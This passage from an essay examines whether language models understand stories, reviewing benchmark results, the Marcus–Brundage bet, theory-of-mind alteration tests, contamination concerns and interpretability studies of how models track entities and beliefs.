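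By 2019, the år *Rebooting AI* came out, several language models had scored above 90 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge after extra training on problems of this kind. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 review by Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and two colleagues, accepts that deep learning passed a test that was supposed to require common sense, but not that machines therefore have common sense. It concludes that the test was a worse measure of common sense than its designers had hoped.

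That concedes more about the test than about deep learning. The sentences were meant to be impossible to solve without commonsense knowledge, but a network trained on text solved them. Either the network had acquired some of that knowledge or the sentences didn't require it. Both possibilities are awkward for anyone who wants to use a short list of questions, including the five about Almanzo, to find out whether a machine has common sense.

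### Short stories, with people for comparison

A model's score is easier to interpret when people have taken the same test. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2024) compares GPT-4's scores with human scores on the Discourse Comprehension Test, which speech therapists had already given to people. The test consists of 12 slightly humorous stories about everyday events, each about 200 words long and easy enough for a ten- or eleven-year-old. Each story has eight yes/no questions, two each on stated main ideas, stated details, implied main ideas and implied details.

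The researchers left out one story because its questions were true/false. In March 2024 they gave the other 11 to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Copilot. They compared its 88 answers with those of 40 adults without brain damage, who had each been tested on five of the stories in an earlier study. The publishers don't make the test public, so the stories were probably not in GPT-4's training data.

GPT-4 never gave a flatly wrong answer. Six times, however, it declined to say yes or no and responded that the story didn't specify. The researchers preferred to give half a point for each of these answers, but also calculated the overall score with no points for them. All six came on questions about implied information, so the choice matters most there:

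| Questions | People | GPT-4, half a point for hedging | GPT-4, no points for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the story | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Only implied | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4 answered 38 of the 44 implied questions correctly and hedged on the other six. The paper does not state the 86.4 percent, which is calculated from these figures. Shultz and colleagues describe GPT-4 as slightly better than people on implied information, but whether that is true depends on whether hedged answers earn half points. With so few questions, the difference from the human score means little either way. GPT-4 seems to have been about as good as an ordinary adult at this task.

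McCarthy wanted a program to be able to say that the newspaper didn't give the robbers' names, and GPT-4's six hedges show that it could give that sort of answer. But the test's designers thought a reader could work out the answers to these questions by inferring a little beyond the text. Five of the six hedges were on questions about implied details, which were also the hardest for people.

GPT-4 included few inferences when the researchers asked for a plain summary of each story. When they asked it to mention main ideas that a reader must infer, it produced, across the 11 stories, 54 that the yes/no questions hadn't covered. A summary or an answer can therefore leave out an inference that the model can make when asked.

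The stories were too easy to show which of the two was the better reader, since both scored above 90 percent overall. The researchers then turned to harder passages from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-4 correctly answered all 14 questions, which covered subjects from pop art to the Dutch tulip trade. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-4 did better than 88 percent of people who take the full exam. The model is now several generations old.

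### Whole novels

A test on a whole novel is harder than a test on a passage because the reader may have to combine facts hundreds of pages apart.

Marzena Karpinska and colleagues described such a test in their 2024 paper *One Thousand and One Pairs*. People who had read 67 recently published works of fiction wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about the books, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. A model received the full text of a book and had to judge both claims in a pair correctly to score, so guessing would earn about 25 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent, and none of the models with freely downloadable weights did better than guessing. Human readers found the task easy. Models did better when a single sentence in the book was enough to judge a claim than when they had to reason about the whole plot, and even their correct judgments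 often came with inaccurate explanations. GPT-4o dates from early 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Marcus has been making predictions about AI and novels since 2022, when Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as flexible and resourceful as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and made five predictions adapted from work with Davis. One in effect extended the Almanzo test to a whole book. It said that even in 2029 no AI would reliably answer questions about a novel it had read, such as what happens and why the characters act as they do. He added that the key would be going beyond the literal text, as he and Davis had explained in *Rebooting AI*.

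The other four predictions were that AI would not be able to follow a movie, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029. In 2024, Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three. Other people soon raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied after a week, and no one has taken the other side of the bet.

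Marcus found a betting opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which announced their bet on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The lopsided stakes reflect Brundage's confidence. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, and may count a task that AI could do at modest cost even if nobody has built the system. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

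The reading task is stricter than in 2022. The novels must now be new, the AI may not read reviews, and it must go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". The first two conditions make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating what critics and students have written about a famous book. Under the last, the model can't be required to read like a literary scholar, and the five Almanzo questions would easily meet that condition.

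The result of the bet may be very weak evidence of how well AI reads, however. The two men class four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most capable people: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and translating proofs. AI has to do at least two of these to reach eight out of ten, so Brundage could lose even if it read every new novel perfectly.

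In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. But on reading alone, they gave a 99 percent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, marked the prediction correct but added that AI could "perhaps" do the reading task. The reviewer thus singled out reading as the task AI was closest to passing, though this was a judgment rather than a score.

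The bet is still open, with a little over a year to run. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that machines still struggled with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. He added that the smartest people can also write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Novel writing is a separate task in the bet, but making things up could also affect the reading task, because a model that sometimes invents plot events cannot answer questions about the plot reliably.

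## Do right answers show that a model understands the story?

A right answer about the wallet scene is weak evidence of understanding today, because a model's training text may have contained both the scene and the answers. *Farmer Boy* is online, and so is the chapter in which Marcus and Davis explain step by step why Thompson slapped his pocket. A model that gives the right reason may be recalling their explanation, a problem researchers call contamination. The two variations that Marcus and Davis imagined, the grandmother's wallet and the robbery at knifepoint, have the same problem because they are in the same chapter. An overview, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), raises the same doubt about GPT-4's high scores on psychologists' published tests.

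In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered all fifteen prompts from Scott Alexander's post. OpenAI did not publish what it trained GPT-4 on, so outsiders could not check whether the training data included the prompts. One reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained it on Marcus's examples. Another pointed out that the blog posts on the web contained GPT-3's mistakes and no better answers, so just training on those posts might not have helped. Someone else had reworded a couple of the examples and slightly changed their context, and GPT-4 did just as well.

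The rewording is the best evidence here, but there are only a couple of examples. A reworded question also usually keeps its old answer, which a model might still recall. An altered-story test is more informative because it changes a detail of a known story so that the correct answer changes too.

### Changing one detail

The best-known tests of this kind come from the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman and concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, passed standard theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" and correctly gave "chocolate" a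 probability of 99 percent.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag out of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95 percent probability to Sam believing the bag held chocolate.

GPT-3.5 did better on a different sentence about the same transparent bag. For "She loves eating", it favored "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had first reported an error here too, but then found an extra space in the prompt, which was apparently enough to make the wrong answer, "chocolate", more likely.

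Ullman argued that one such failure should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it memorized the small products, rather than credit it with 99 percent of multiplication. The argument is good, but it only works if the altered question has a clear answer. *A T-o-M test*, a 2024 blog post, reported that GPT-4 and about a dozen other chatbots answered "chocolate" to the transparent-bag story. A reader commented that they had also answered "chocolate", because the story doesn't say whether Sam looks at the contents or only at the label. GPT-3.5 got this reader's clearer version right. But GPT-4 still failed when the blogger added that Sam opened the bag and ate from it, and that failure is hard to blame on ambiguity.

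In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story in small steps to find the cause of the errors. Their results suggest that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This inference is much like the knowledge about pockets and wallets that Marcus and Davis listed.

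Ullman apologized in a footnote for probably spoiling these tests by publishing them. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories on the same principles. They gave them to models of 2025, mostly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each story had two questions, and full marks required a sound explanation as well as the right answer. These are the scores out of 2 for each story:

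| Situation in the story | Claude, reasoning on | GPT-5 | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabeled box is see-through | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The man cannot read the sign | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A friend has told him what is in the box | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| He filled and labeled the box himself | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Someone phones to say he will move the flower | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The flower is in a clear container | 0 | 1 | 0 |
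| The flower is on a container, not in it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The researchers expected the answer "suitcase", because the flower is in plain view, and every model got this wrong. Claude's written reasoning called the story a classic false-belief task, so it may well have been following the familiar pattern. But the story ends as Adu enters the room, without the sentence in Ullman's version in which the character looks around. A sensible reader could answer that Adu will first look on the chest, so this failure is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the story.

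Claude made another, more revealing error on a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, since Jake had just put them there himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that such models could already solve the problem and that reasoning mainly helps them reach the solution more consistently.

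A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a more standard false-belief task, adapted from a 2007 experiment with people. GPT-5 put nearly all the probability on the correct container in every condition. The older GPT-4o put only 43 percent on the correct container in one condition.

A hypothetical altered-story test could change the wallet scene so that Thompson has stuffed a pair of folded gloves into the pocket where he keeps his wallet. When Almanzo asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, Thompson slaps the pocket and feels a bulge that he takes for the wallet. The question is whether Thompson now thinks he has lost his wallet. A reader should answer no, but a model that repeats the familiar story would answer yes, because Wilder's Thompson shouts that he has lost it.

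The test should also include a question about where the wallet really is. The answer is still "with Almanzo", so the question would identify a model that had only learned to reverse the usual answers whenever a story looks altered. Changing the names and objects would make the original story harder to recognize.

### Looking inside the models

Ullman thought that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind. We judge behavior partly by what we think produces it, so we don't feel obliged to answer a recorded message that wishes us a nice day. To judge a language model this way, researchers have to find out how it gets its answers.

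As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether these numbers record the state of the things a text describes. They tested two models, BART and T5, on texts about beakers of colored liquid and texts from text-adventure games. They trained a probe, a simple program that uses the numbers to predict facts such as whether a chest is empty.

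In the games, the probe on T5 got every fact right for 96.9 percent of the objects and pairs of objects, but it recovered the complete situation only 53.8 percent of the time. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 74.1 percent of the objects and pairs. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, point out that later work found most of the probes' accuracy came from such trivial cases.

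A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. To test this, Li and colleagues ran the model on one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied. They then copied the numbers for the second beaker from the second run into the first, so that both beakers were empty, which neither text described. After this change, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 wrote made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent without it. This is better evidence than the probe's scores, though the texts were very simple.

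In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues applied the same method to what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't know. The researchers studied Llama-3-70B most closely and reported similar results for two other open models.

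They ran the model on this story with a question whose answer was "coffee". They also ran it on a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so that the answer was "tea". Then they copied the numbers at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, from the second run into the first. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the effect depended on which layer they copied:

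- From late layers, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". By this stage the model had already retrieved the word, so the copy carried the word across.
- From middle layers, the answer changed to "beer", which is the right answer to neither story.

The second result is surprising because, in the middle layers, the copied numbers worked as a pointer to whichever drink the story mentioned first, rather than standing for "tea". That drink was beer in the first story and tea in the second.

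Prakash and colleagues worked out the rest of the process with similar swaps. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for a character and a container together with their drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's position, then uses that position to fetch the word. The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

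The researchers also added sentences about who could see whom. When they copied the numbers the model had computed for these sentences from a story in which one character could watch the other into a story in which that character couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model was therefore using information about what each character could have seen. A reader needs this kind of information to work out that Thompson didn't know his wallet was gone.

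Each experiment used 80 stories built from a template. The model already answered all of them correctly, so the results explain its successes but not how often it fails. The stories stated outright who could see whom, whereas Wilder leaves readers to infer what Thompson knows. The models date from 2024. A follow-up, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), distinguishes where a model stores a value from the mechanism that selects what a character believes or what is actually true. It leaves open whether any of this counts as belief.

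Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models on lists of instructions for putting objects into boxes, moving them and taking them out. Just before the answer, a probe could identify with nearly 90 percent accuracy which of the mentioned objects were in the box that the question asked about. It could locate objects across all the boxes less than 30 percent of the time. The models seemed to gather the relevant facts only when a question made clear which box mattered, which is less like a human reader's running picture of events.

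This shortcut causes mistakes. When an instruction removes an object, the model tags the object as removed, largely regardless of which box it came from. Tang and colleagues predicted that telling a model to remove a hat from Box 0 would make it treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake 84 percent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B made it 49 percent of the time. The smaller model also usually failed to track objects that were removed and later returned, as Thompson's wallet is in the story, but the larger one failed only 1 percent of the time.

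Models do much better on more natural stories. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves an object, such as a wallet, from a bag to a box. They gave 48 people up to 40 seconds to read each story. When people had to name the object's location themselves, they were right about 75 percent of the time, while two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects with nonsense words, such as "gallel" for "wallet", hardly affected the models.

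The human score is oddly low. People missed about one in eight of even the easiest questions, where a book goes into a basket and stays there, so some participants probably weren't paying much attention. The models' scores are more important, because information about where wallets usually go couldn't have given them the right answers to the questions with nonsense words.

### The 2019 premises

Marcus and Davis were right that deep learning trains models on correlations, but they inferred that the models would learn nothing more structured, which is false of language models. An association between words cannot explain why the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", because the second story didn't mention beer. Drożdż and Heilbron's work with nonsense words supports the same conclusion.

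Marcus and Davis were right that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, in the sense that nobody built one in. Training produced an indirect way, which keeps track of who filled which container but is not reliable. The mistake about the hat is a failure of compositionality, since the model acts on "remove the hat" and neglects "from Box 0". The lack of a built-in method therefore no longer shows that a network cannot read the wallet scene, but it helps explain why one might make mistakes.

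The premise about background knowledge was wrong about language models. Even GPT-3 could explain that Mr. Hug gave the robbers money because he feared for his life, though the newspaper never mentioned his fear. As before, only a point about reliability remains. Claude's answers about the shoe box show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it until somebody asks a further question.

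Whether deep learning can build a cognitive model depends on what counts as one. In 2020, Marcus asked for entities, their properties, and a record of what each character knew and when. Prakash and colleagues found simple versions of the first two and at least part of the last. The models that Tang and colleagues examined don't seem to keep a full record updated after every sentence, but they have something close to a cognitive model if it is enough to work out the relevant part when asked. The stricter definition, which requires the full record, might also exclude many human readers, since people often settle for a rough understanding of what they read, according to research that Drożdż and Heilbron cite.

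Marcus could fairly claim the lookbacks as support for symbols, because a pointer that works for any drink is a lot like a variable. He had said he would count such a discovery as a victory for both symbols and neural networks. But training produced these pointers without anyone designing them, which he and Davis had doubted would happen.

### Did the standard move?

Marcus's critics say that he publicizes a model's failures, a newer model fixes them, and he moves on to others. In one later case, he reported that ChatGPT had left several states out of a table of all the US states. He had used GPT-4o. A critic gave the same requests to o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had already released, and it made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. Another critic argued that if some kinds of problem stayed hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that new models kept failing.

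A defender replied that nobody has an exact definition of humanlike intelligence, so looking for new gaps is a legitimate way to test for it. That is reasonable when the claim is about general intelligence. But Marcus and Davis's 2019 claim was about reading a story, so failures at other tasks can't show that it still holds.

Marcus and Davis have a better answer, which is that their standard was always reliability. Their original claim about the wallet questions included the word "reliably." In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) accepts that language models have improved a great deal but maintains that they still hallucinate (make things up) and cannot reason reliably. "Hundreds of models, always the same failure modes," he writes. As a recent example, he gives a muddled conversation in which ChatGPT insisted that there is a seahorse emoji, though none exists.

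This answers the charge that he changed his standard, but it leaves open how reliable a reader has to be. Marcus's essay gives no error rate for questions about stories, and people make mistakes on those too. Inventing an emoji is an error about the world, whereas the Almanzo questions are about a passage the model is given. Marcus also writes that a normal seven-year-old has a rich model of the world and that GPT "is still just faking it". The lookbacks are evidence that this isn't true of all language models, at least for very simple stories.

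Marcus also argues that language models are only a partial solution because they now rely on external tools such as calculators and Python interpreters. This is a good point about arithmetic, where the tool may be doing the calculation. It matters little for the wallet scene, because a calculator can't work out why a man slaps his pocket. The Llama models in the experiments on beliefs and moving objects used no such tools. Writing out steps does help reasoning models, as Claude's scores suggest, but the same network writes those steps, in ordinary words.
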